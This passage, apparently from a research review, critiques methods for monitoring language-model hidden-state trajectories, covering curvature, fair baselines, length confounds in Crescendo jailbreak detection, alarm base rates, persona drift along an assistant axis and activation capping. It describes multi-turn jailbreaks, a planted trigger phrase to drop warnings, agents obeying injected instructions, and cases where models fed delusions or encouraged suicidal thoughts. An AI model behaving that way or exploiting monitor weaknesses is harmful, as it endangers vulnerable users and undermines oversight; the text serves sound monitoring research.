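Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also found a second source of apparent drift in the process with a fixed point described above. In many dimensions, a path that starts at the fixed point first moves away like a random walk, then stays at a nearly constant distance from it. That distance is $1/\sqrt{1 - \varphi^2}$ times the length of the noise added at each turn. With $\varphi = 0.9$ and noise of length 1, the distance is 1.0 after one turn, 1.9 after five, 2.2 after ten and 2.3 after twenty. A chart of these distances would show early drift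 that levels off, although the same rule applies at every turn.

### Bending from token to token

Most of the evidence on what curvature tracks comes from paths over tokens rather than turns. This work began with Hosseini and Fedorenko, who borrowed an idea from vision research. The idea is that a system that has to predict what comes next may arrange its successive internal states closer to a straight line, because a straight line is easy to extend.

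They ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers, and averaged the angles between successive steps in each sentence. The angles fell from the first layer to the middle layers and then, on average, rose again toward the output. An untrained copy of the model did not show this pattern. Among five models with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, the larger ones straightened the paths more. A small model trained on 1 million words barely straightened them, and the effect grew with 10 million and 100 million words, then levelled off.

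The researchers also gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven. In the middle layers, its continuations had straighter paths than the human originals. Sentences with less predictable words had more sharply bent paths.

The trajectories are straight only in a relative sense, with average angles between roughly 100 and 130 degrees in the paper's plots. A straight line has an angle of 0 degrees, a random walk 90, and independent noise 120, because the cosine between successive steps of independent noise is −1/2. A fall from 120 to 110 degrees raises the step cosine from −0.50 to −0.34. In the model with a fixed point, this corresponds to a state that keeps about 32 percent of its previous deviation from that point instead of none. Straightening could therefore occur simply because the middle layers hold information that changes slowly, such as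 the topic of the sentence. Hosseini and Fedorenko write that their experiments can't distinguish this possibility from direct prediction of the next state.

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) later connected the angle to the model's uncertainty in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They averaged the last three angles before each token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and compared this "contextual curvature" with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Sharper bends went with higher entropy, most clearly in the middle layers, but the correlation peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature alone accounted for at most about 2 percent of the variance in entropy. In Pythia, the connection was weak at the start of training and rose sharply around 0.7 percent of the way through.

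King and colleagues also tried to change the entropy by changing the path. They pushed the state at one token by a fifth of the length of the next step, in 300 ways per token. When the push lay in the plane of the two latest steps, or along the main directions of the sentence's own path, changes in curvature accompanied changes in entropy. They found no reliable relation for pushes in random directions or in directions common to all the data. This is better evidence than a correlation, but a push along the path changes the content of the state as well as the angle of the path, and either could affect the prediction.

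In a third experiment, they trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature. The models with straighter paths had slightly lower entropy and predicted held-out text about as well as before. The comparison covered only sentences whose curvature had moved in the intended direction.

Context can straighten a path too, at least when the text continues a pattern. Hosseini and colleagues assigned 36 common words to the points of a six-by-six grid and gave Gemma 2 27B random walks over the grid, written as lists of words. They measured the path over five-word test walks that the model had not seen. The middle layers straightened these walks more after a long context (up to 1,024 tokens) than after a short one, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference was 1.39 standard deviations with the rescaled Menger curvature, but both measures come from the same angles, so the second adds little independent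 evidence. Across five context lengths, average straightening rose with the scores the model gave to valid next words (a correlation of 0.99).

The relation disappeared when the task was to answer questions from examples. Given pairs of countries and capitals, Gemma's path over the fixed text between question and answer became straighter with each example. The path over the answer itself didn't change, even though the researchers looked only at cases the model got right. With riddles, the path over the answer became less straight after eight examples. Bending seems to track how well a sequence continues a familiar pattern rather than whether the model is doing its task correctly, and a monitor for bad behaviour needs information about the task.

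Speed and direction also vary with position in a sentence. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that paths are straightest at the last word of a sentence and that the longest steps come just after it. A researcher who records the state at the end of a sentence in one turn and in the middle of a sentence in the next could mistake this difference for a change between turns.

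Barenholtz provides the clearest evidence that speed and direction carry different information, although the outcome is human reading time. The study compared GPT-2's hidden states with the reading times of 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time. Speed and extrapolation error had a correlation of only 0.16. In a model that also included each word's predictability, people read slightly faster at words where the hidden state took a long step and slightly slower where it left its extrapolated line. Combining the two measures into a single "movement" score would have partly cancelled both effects.

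### Similar steps and shuffled text

Steps can also be compared between texts, to see whether two paths take the same steps in the same order. Zhou and colleagues wrote the same logical arguments about different topics and in different languages. Hidden-state positions grouped mainly by topic. Texts with the same logic had more similar steps and Menger curvature, even across topics. Shuffling the statements removed this similarity but not the similarity in position.

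In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) applied the same measures to 2,550 responses to 381 instructions, each response steered toward one of 70 concepts. For example, one answer to a question about losing weight was written as software installation instructions. They split the responses into 29,484 segments, mostly sentences or lines, and averaged the hidden states over each segment. The model read each segment once after all the earlier ones and once alone. The table shows how similar the paths of two responses to the same instruction were, averaged over six models. Similarity is a cosine for positions, steps and accelerations, and a correlation for Menger curvature.

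| Measure | With context, original order | With context, shuffled | Segment alone, original order | Segment alone, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Step | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Acceleration | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Menger curvature | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

With context, steps had a similarity of 0.16 between responses that shared only a steering concept and 0.11 between responses that shared only a genre (code, text or mathematics). So the direction of movement reflects the steering concept more than the genre. Menger curvature was much less sensitive to segment order when the model read the segments in context. Jafari and colleagues attribute this to structure that the accumulated context still shares after shuffling.

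Position may look uninformative here partly because hidden states in a model usually share a large component, like the fixed point $m$ in the baseline above, which makes any two states similar whatever the text. Subtracting one state from the next removes this component, so it affects positions but not steps. A fairer comparison would first subtract the average state from every position.

When the model read each segment alone, with no memory of the earlier ones, the steps were almost as similar (0.29) as when it read the segments in context (0.31). Most of the similarity must therefore come from the text itself, because two answers to the same question tend to cover the same points in the same order. Similarly, two conversations may show similar velocities only because the people in them asked for similar things in a similar order.

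## Comparing trajectory features fairly with a single-snapshot probe

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes a language model's memory of a conversation as all the keys and values stored from earlier tokens, and the vector at the latest token as only a summary of the current step. Earlier states may therefore hold information that affects later behaviour but that a snapshot probe can't access.

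Suppose a user writes at turn 3, "If I ever say 'blue', drop your usual warnings." By turn 12 nobody has said "blue", and the model doesn't need to carry the instruction in its current state. When the user says it at turn 13, an attention head can retrieve the instruction from turn 3. A snapshot at turn 12 could therefore miss the instruction, while the state saved at turn 3 probably contains it.

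A snapshot would be enough if the latest state were a belief state, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines as a summary $b_t$ that predicts the rest of the text as well as the full history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the tokens still to come. If the hidden state $h_t$ met this condition, no path feature could improve on the best possible snapshot probe. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that the final vector of a next-token predictor can fail to be a belief state. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points to a likely reason: attention can look back at any earlier token, so nothing pushes the model to compress its history into one summary.

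The proof shows that the loss can happen, but not that it is common. A path with one vector per turn also captures only a small part of the model's memory. Anyone who has the weights can compute the path from the transcript, so it adds no new information and at best makes the existing information easier to read.

### Four reasons for a higher score

When a trajectory feature beats a snapshot probe on the same conversations, it may have recovered history that the latest state lost, as in the "blue" example. Researchers hope this is the cause, but three others can produce the same gain.

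One reason a trajectory feature can outperform a single-snapshot probe is that it removes the conversation's own baseline. For example, a projection might rise by 2 in conversations that are about to go wrong. Its starting level depends on the topic and system prompt, and varies across conversations with a standard deviation of 3. Each reading adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A snapshot then has a difference of 2 against a spread of $\sqrt{9+1} \approx 3.2$, which gives an AUROC of 0.67 if everything is normally distributed. Subtracting the first reading cancels the starting level but adds that reading's noise, so the spread falls to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ and the AUROC rises to 0.84. If starting levels had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the snapshot would score 0.90 and subtraction would lower it to 0.84. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a monitor for privacy violations, uses "activation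 velocity", the change in the hidden state since the previous turn, which can benefit in the same way.

A trajectory feature can also outperform a single-snapshot probe by averaging out noise. The average of four independent readings has half the noise of one, whatever their order. Averaging matters most for single-token readings, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues judged too unstable to monitor as a path.

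The remaining explanation is the length confound, in which features leak elapsed time. If harmful conversations in a dataset are longer than harmless ones, any feature that grows with every turn will separate them. Removing the turn number from a classifier's inputs may not help. Kulkarni removed it after finding that it introduced a length confound, and detection improved by 1.2 points. But the five remaining path features include path length and average speed, and path length divided by average speed gives the exact number of steps so far.

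A gain from trajectory features supports the claim that dynamics matter only if it comes from recovering history or removing a baseline. Removing a baseline is weaker support because it requires only one stored state from the start of the conversation and doesn't use the trajectory's speed or bends.

### Leaked time in simulated jailbreaks

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show in *PSYCHOPASS* how much of a result can come from leaked information about time. They ran 7,525 simulated attacks with Crescendo, a method that starts with innocent questions and goes slightly further with each request, building on the model's last reply. Llama 3.1 8B generated the attacks on four target models, and a judge model scored every reply. An attack counted as a success as soon as a reply scored above 0.8, and as a failure if no reply had done so after eight turns. Overall, 69.6 percent of attacks succeeded.

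Every conversation in the study is an attack, so the classifiers predict whether an attack will succeed, not whether a conversation is an attack. The paths consist of text embeddings rather than hidden states. Ozmen and Majumdar turned each message into a vector in two ways, with TF-IDF (word counts weighted to favor rarer words) and with a Qwen embedding model. For the whole conversation and for each speaker separately, they then computed path length, net displacement, directness, speed and several time-series features, such as the longest stretch over which a coordinate never rises.

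The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 when the features included the number of turns, which was the most important feature. Without it, the AUROC was still 0.991, and path length became the most important feature. The experimental design explains this, because every failed attack ran for exactly eight turns, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. Even if 2 percent of the successes had come only at turn eight, turn count alone would have an AUROC of 0.99.

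The same flaw is more extreme in the CoSafe conversations that *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses to test text-based risk scores. All 750 risky sessions have three turns and all 1,050 others have one, so turn count alone has an AUROC of 1.0. When every session had three turns, the AUROC of one risk score fell to 0.08, which means it ranked risky sessions below harmless ones almost every time.

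### What remains at equal length

To remove the confound, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only attacks that lasted at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9 percent were successes. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the encoder and the classifier.

No group of features was reliably important in all four combinations of encoder and classifier. With word counts, the leading features were the longest non-rising stretch and the timing of unusually low values. With the embedding model, the leading feature was path length. At equal length, path length is average speed multiplied by a constant, so it can't leak the turn count here. Circularity, the tendency to loop back, was not reliably important in any combination.

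They then hid the later turns, retrained the classifiers, and compared them with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content. The table gives AUROCs for the word-count encoder.

| Turns visible | Path features, logistic regression | Path features, boosted trees | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
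| 2 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The path features predict the outcome a little better than chance from two turns, but several problems make it hard to attribute this to the shape of the path.

The six-turn pool contains nearly all the failures but only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successes. It leaves out the quick attacks, which are most of the ones a monitor would need to catch. Nobody could know at turn two which attacks would still be running at turn six. The figures for six visible turns have a different problem, because the visible turns include the harmful reply when an attack succeeded at turn six.

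The features might also be picking up which model was attacked, since the path includes the target's replies and models differ in the style and length of their replies. Attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time against gpt-oss-120b, 69 percent against Llama, 80 percent against the Mistral model and 81 percent against the Qwen model. If the four had equal shares of the full pool, ranking attacks by target model alone would give an AUROC of about 0.66, though the rates in the six-turn pool may differ. Comparing the features with a baseline that uses only the target's name would settle the question.

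Llama Guard is a weak baseline because it is designed to detect harmful content and was not trained on these attacks. A text classifier trained on the same prefixes and outcomes would be a much better test of whether trajectory features add anything beyond the text.

### The mathematics behind the study

Ozmen and Majumdar also give a theoretical account of their results. They assume that length and shape features follow normal distributions among successes and among failures, with equal spread and no dependence between length and shape. Let $d$ be the distance between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. Then

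$$d_{\text{full}}^2 = d_{\text{length}}^2 + d_{\text{shape}}^2, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to $d_{\text{full}} = 3.35$ and one of 0.70 to $d_{\text{shape}} = 0.74$. This leaves $d_{\text{length}} = 3.27$, so they attribute 95.1 percent of the squared separation to length.

That percentage doesn't test the theory, because they found the length term by solving the equation for it, and any full score above the shape score would have produced some percentage. The assumptions also fail, because failed attacks all last eight turns and so don't vary in length. The formula does make one checkable prediction, an AUROC of about 0.99 for turn count alone, but they don't report that baseline.

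Their early-detection result is an upper bound, $\exp(-d^2/8)$, on the error rate of a classifier that uses one feature. At $d = 0.74$ the bound is 93 percent, while random guessing has an error rate of only 50 percent. The bound falls below 50 percent only when $d$ exceeds about 2.35, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95. They also infer from the scores on short prefixes that the groups separate within a turn or two. But the AUROC of 0.61 at two turns corresponds to $d = 0.39$, about half the value at six turns.

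The last result is that two encoders will give the same AUROC if they rank conversations in the same order on every feature. Similar AUROCs don't show that the rankings match, and the fact that different features matter under each encoder suggests they don't. The experiment shows the length confound well enough without the theory.

### A ladder of baselines

Each of the four reasons suggests a simpler predictor that would achieve the same gain. To support a claim about dynamics, trajectory features should outperform all of these predictors on the same conversations.

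| Baseline | Input at turn $t$ | What a clear gain over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Turn count | Number of turns and tokens so far | The feature only leaks elapsed time |
| Text classifier | The messages so far | The wording is enough |
| Snapshot probe | $h_t$ | The current state is enough |
| Pooled probe | Average or maximum of $h_1, \ldots, h_t$ | The gain comes from averaging out noise |
| Snapshot minus first state | $h_t - h_1$ | The gain comes from removing the conversation's baseline |
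| Path features | Speed, path length, step cosine and so on, added to the best baseline above | |

Turn count is the simplest baseline and can be strong. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether coding agents would fail. For one agent, a baseline of three numbers (token position, its logarithm and the turn count) beat the best probe on a hidden state of 2,048 numbers by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC at each of four points in the run. The hidden states also encoded length almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.98. A snapshot probe can therefore pick up elapsed time just as a path feature can, so a path feature that beats the probe may still owe its advantage to elapsed time.

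Other surface features should get the same treatment. *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of agent runs in which some agents obey instructions planted by an attacker, includes a deliberately crude baseline that uses six numbers per run, including the step count and the number of outside recipients the agent contacted, and no information about order. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.734. It flagged 88 percent of the runs that the attacker had fully taken over but only 8 percent of the partial takeovers, so a sequence model would have to do better on the partial takeovers to justify its use.

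The text classifier needs the same training data and conversation prefix as the probe. If it does equally well, the operator may not need access to hidden states.

Pooling has to cover the same turns as the path features. Otherwise the path features include more of the history, and a gain could come from the extra turns rather than from the order of the turns.

If the first message is already hostile, subtracting the first state removes that evidence. Giving the probe both $h_1$ and $h_t$ is safer, because a linear probe can then learn to subtract $h_1$ from $h_t$, ignore $h_1$, or do something in between. With agents that cheat, there is the same choice between using a projection's recent rise and using its level.

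Path features should be added to the best baseline, using the same type of classifier with the same amount of tuning. Resampling whole conversations and recomputing both scores each time then gives a confidence interval for the difference. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on two small models solving maths problems. The baseline used only the problem's labelled difficulty and topic, simple counts from its text and the model's name. Bulut then added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the answer, some of which described hidden-state geometry. The AUROC for eventual success went from 0.83 to 0.85, with an interval for the change of −0.05 to +0.17. For a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78. These results give no evidence that the added measurements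 help, but the test set had only 17 problems, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Splitting the data

All turns of a conversation belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Turns 8 and 9 share most of their context, so a probe trained on one can recognise the other without learning anything about harm. Splitting by conversation may still be too lenient. Ozmen and Majumdar ran two attacks for each harmful objective and describe splitting only by conversation, so the same objective could appear on both sides.

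Grouping by task or objective solves that problem, but a probe can still learn which kinds of task tend to go wrong. Bulut separates the two sources of information with a formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda \, \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. With one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and we can't tell from the pooled score whether the probe detects anything about the attempt itself. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the hidden states of the first four tokens of an answer. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than guessing. For conversations, the equivalent test is to run the same opening many times and compare the runs that went wrong with the ones that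 didn't.

Data from different sources needs a further check, because a classifier can infer the label from the source. Kulkarni combines generated conversations, real chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and SafeDialBench, a set of scripted attacks with no harmless conversations. A classifier can score perfectly on SafeDialBench by recognising its style. Kulkarni's detector caught none of the SafeDialBench attacks when he trained it without that set, and it flagged every real chat, harmless or not, when he trained it without the real chats. Scores on a source left out of training are the best available guide to how a classifier will behave on new traffic.

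### Thresholds and prefixes

Comparing detection rates is of little use unless the false-positive rates match. In Kulkarni's tests, a classifier based on word counts caught 95.1 percent of attacks, and the best hidden-state detector caught 89.4 percent. But the word-count classifier also flagged 58.6 percent of harmless conversations, while the hidden-state detector flagged only 2.4 percent. A fair comparison would use separate data to set both thresholds so that each method flags the same share of harmless conversations, such as 1 percent, and then count the attacks each one catches.

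It also matters whether the false-positive rate is measured per turn or per conversation. Kulkarni flags a conversation if any of its turns crosses the threshold, so longer conversations have more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless turn had an independent 0.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold, the false-positive rate would be 2.5 percent for a 5-turn conversation and 9.5 percent for a 20-turn one. Reporting the rate separately for short and long conversations would show this effect.

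A forecast must also use only information available when it is made. Aligning conversations by the harmful reply and using the five turns before it breaks this rule, because the timing of that reply isn't known in advance and harmless conversations have no such reply to align by. Checkpoints at a fraction of the final length have the same problem, since the 25 percent mark is turn 2 of an 8-turn conversation but turn 10 of a 40-turn one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect with a rebuilt failure predictor, which had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25 percent mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of history. The final length alone scored 0.614, so most of the apparent advantage came from information about the future.

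The alternative is to count turns from the start, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do with their own predictors. At turn 5, one takes every conversation still running in which the harmful behaviour has not yet occurred, gives the classifier turns 1 to 5, and asks whether the behaviour occurs in, say, the next three turns. Repeating the test at turns 6, 7 and so on shows how the forecast improves. Every conversation in each test has the same number of turns, so the classifier can't use turn count to make its prediction, although it could still use the number of tokens.

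### How many alarms are real

Kulkarni's best detector, with its 89.4 percent detection and 2.4 percent false positives, looks strong enough to deploy. In its test set, 963 of the 1,797 conversations are attacks, so about 98 percent of the alarms are real. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary use. At one attack per thousand conversations, the detector catches 89 of the 100 attacks in every 100,000 conversations and raises $0.024 \times 99{,}900 \approx 2{,}398$ false alarms, so the share of real alarms is

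$$\frac{89.4}{89.4 + 2{,}397.6} \approx 3.6\%,$$

or about 4 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of attack.

| Attacks | Caught per 100,000 conversations | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,940 | 2,160 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 894 | 2,376 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89 | 2,398 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 2,400 | 0.4% |

The 2.4 percent false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from about 20 false alarms among 834 harmless conversations. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1.6 to 3.7 percent. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, between 2 and 5 percent of alarms would be real. On the real chats alone, the same detector caught 55.3 percent of attacks with a 5.4 percent false positive rate, so 1 percent of alarms would be real at the same attack rate.

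If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of harmless conversations, far more than most of these studies have. The detector could still be useful as a first filter, since it would cut 100,000 conversations to about 2,500 for a slower and more accurate reviewer. Blocking every user it flags would punish about 27 innocent people for each attacker caught.

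## Persona drift measured along a concept direction

Slow drift is much easier to detect in a hidden state's projection onto a suitable direction than in the whole hidden state. Lu and colleagues built such a direction, the assistant axis, for this purpose in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Building the assistant axis

They started with 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts for each role and one set of 240 questions for all roles. Different characters should answer these questions differently, for example when asked how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question gives 1,200 responses per role.

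A judge model then marked each response as full, partial or no role-play. In full role-play the model takes on the character and never mentions being an AI. For each role with at least ten such responses, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all response tokens to get one vector, $\bar{h}_r$. They also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model as itself, either without a system prompt or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". The assistant axis at a given layer is the difference between this default average and the mean of the $R$ role vectors:

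$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r.$$

Both averages come from the same questions, so most of the questions' effect cancels out. A high projection means the model is close to its default character, and a low one means it is closer to the average role.

Principal component analysis of the role vectors gives a similar direction without using the default answers. In all three models, the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the assistant axis at the middle layer. The default assistant lay 3 percent of the way in from the edge of the roles' range on this component, compared with 27 to 50 percent on the next nine. Lu and colleagues still recommend the difference of averages because the first component does not separate assistant-like roles from the others in every model. It failed to do so in Llama 3.1 70B.

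The full procedure takes about 330,000 role-play responses per model, but a much smaller one seems to be enough. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B from 30 roles and 50 questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs.

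### Which conversations drift

To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Each of these four domains had five user characters with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user. The model under study had no system prompt.

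Projections stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding conversations and mostly did in writing conversations too. Gemma drifted somewhat in the writing conversations, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, projections fell much lower in all three models and with all three simulated users. Llama drifted most when the subject was AI subjectivity.

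The simulated users may have made the drift larger than it would be with real people, because they were instructed to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in their conversation partner. The instructions were the same in all four domains, so they don't explain why therapy differs from coding. Also, each point on the published curves averages only the conversations still running at that turn. If the conversations that ended early had higher projections, the average would fall even if no single conversation drifted.

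### The latest message and the next position

Drift over 15 turns suggests momentum, meaning that a model already moving away from the assistant persona tends to keep moving away whatever the user writes next. Momentum would give trajectory monitors a clear advantage, because the last few steps would help predict the next one.

In the regressions on user messages, the latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's position but only 10 percent of the variance in the change in position. A model with no memory at all would produce nearly the same pair of numbers, so they are little evidence that the model's own past explains the change.

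Let $p_t$ be the position of the reply at turn $t$, scaled to have a variance of 1. In a memoryless model,

$$p_t = u_t + e_t,$$

where the latest message determines $u_t$, which has variance $R^2$, and $e_t$ is fresh noise. Users tend to stay on a subject, so $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ have a correlation of $\rho$. The change $p_t - p_{t-1}$ then has a variance of $2(1 - \rho R^2)$. A regression that has only the latest message knows $u_t$, and its best guess for $u_{t-1}$ is $\rho u_t$. It therefore predicts a change of $(1-\rho)u_t$, which explains a share of

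$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{(1-\rho)^2 R^2}{2(1 - \rho R^2)}.$$

With $R^2 = 0.65$, the middle of the reported range, and $\rho = 0.5$, this is (0.25 × 0.65) / (2 × 0.675), or about 0.12. The table shows other correlations and how much variance a regression would explain if it also included the previous message.

| Correlation between successive messages | Change explained by the latest message | Change explained by the latest two messages |
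|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The correlation of 0.5 is assumed, but plausible, since one message about grief usually follows another. A correlation of 0.56 gives exactly the reported 10 percent. We should therefore expect the low figure for change even without momentum, so it is not evidence that drift builds on itself, though models with momentum could also give 10 percent.

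The correlation between one change and the next would be a better test for momentum. If the similarity between messages fades at a constant rate, the memoryless model predicts a correlation of about −0.38. It is negative for the same reason that the step cosine is negative for a state that forgets. Momentum raises the correlation, and strong momentum would make it positive. A stricter test would predict the next position from the latest message and the previous position, then check whether adding the previous change improves the prediction. Both tests need only the projections and messages that a drift study already has.

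A memoryless hidden state can still drift over 15 turns if the user's messages drift. People in distress tend to disclose more at turn 10 than at turn 1, and a warm reply may invite a more intimate message. A monitor that reads only the text could detect this trend, because it comes from the messages rather than from the hidden state's own dynamics. Lu and colleagues clustered the messages and found that the lowest projections followed emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on itself or describe its experience, and requests for a specific authorial voice. Bounded tasks, technical questions, edits and how-to requests kept projections high.

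In one of their case studies, such requests quickly reversed the drift. The user began with a jailbreak that told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and the projection dropped. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, but rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these requests, the projection returned to the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently given unethical information until then, but it refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the reruns.

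### Memory without momentum

Earlier turns do affect the model's character, however. Beckmann and Butlin tested this in a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but edited the keys and values stored for the model's own past replies, shifting them about 15 percent toward the assistant along the axis at layers 32 to 47. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered a judge's rating of the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9.

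So the model partly reconstructs its character by attending to its own earlier replies, and a purely memoryless account is too simple. But a monitor doesn't need to track the trajectory to capture this kind of memory, because attention carries it into the current hidden states. The experiment also gives no evidence that the speed or direction of earlier movement matters, since the edit changed the positions of the past replies but not the order of events.

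In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near the assistant end only while it was writing its replies. The projections at the user's tokens hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that during user messages, the same direction represents the user instead of the model's character. If so, a projection averaged over both speakers would mix the two.

### From position to harmful replies

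Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection comes before bad behaviour. They combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns. They then continued each one with 440 harmful requests and measured how often the model complied. The projection of the first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second replies, so it explained 15 to 27 percent of the variance in that rate. First replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

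The experiment forecasts the outcome from a single earlier hidden state. With only one state, there is no step, speed or curvature to measure, so the experiment can't show whether a trajectory would predict the outcome better.

It also doesn't show how much information the projection adds beyond the text. The role prompt shapes both the first reply and the second, and anyone who reads "demon" in the prompt can guess that harmful replies may follow. The angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful replies more often. A text classifier that reads the role prompt would distinguish the two roles, so the projection should have to outperform that baseline.

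In this experiment, explicit prompts set the roles, whereas the drift in the therapy-like conversations was gradual. The evidence of harm from gradual drift consists of a few case studies. In one, Qwen told a user with growing delusions, whose family had become worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The projection fell in both as the replies became worse, but a few selected conversations can't provide a false-positive rate. Many emotional conversations with a model end well, and an alarm based on low projections would probably flag a lot of them.

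### Activation capping

The axis also offers a way to intervene. Activation capping sets a minimum for the projection and raises any hidden state that falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

Here $v$ is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection the method allows. If $\tau$ is 10 and the projection is 7, the min term in the formula is −3, so the method adds $3v$ and the projection becomes 10. If the projection is 12, the min term is 0 and the state doesn't change. Ordinary steering pushes every state by the same amount, including those already in the normal range.

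Lu and colleagues chose $\tau$ from the projections of the 912,000 responses they had collected while mapping the roles and traits. The 25th percentile worked best, and it was close to the average for the default assistant. Capping a single layer wasn't enough. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Lu and colleagues did not report capping for Gemma.

On 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful persona with a harmful question, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Scores on four tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, stayed about the same, and some settings raised a few of them slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same prompts and tests, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts. When they replayed the case studies with capping and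 the original user messages, Qwen no longer reinforced the delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

Capping supports the view that low projections contribute to the harm, but it provides no evidence about trajectories because it treats each hidden state separately. The correction is the same whether the projection fell slowly or all at once.

The English threshold doesn't carry over to other languages. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B and found cosines with the English axis from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains only part of the difference, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. When they projected the model's default state in each language onto the English axis, only English was above the English minimum. Capping would therefore alter the model's ordinary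 behaviour in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. A monitor with an English threshold would raise false alarms in these languages, and if a user switched from English to Swahili mid-conversation, the projection would probably drop suddenly in a way that looks like drift.

Yoo and colleagues also confirmed that the direction influences behaviour. They gave Qwen a jailbreak, translated into nine languages, that tells it to play an unscrupulous character. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51 percent of the harmful requests. The strongest reported steering toward the assistant lowered this to 23 percent, and steering away from it raised it to 58 percent.

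### Persona vectors

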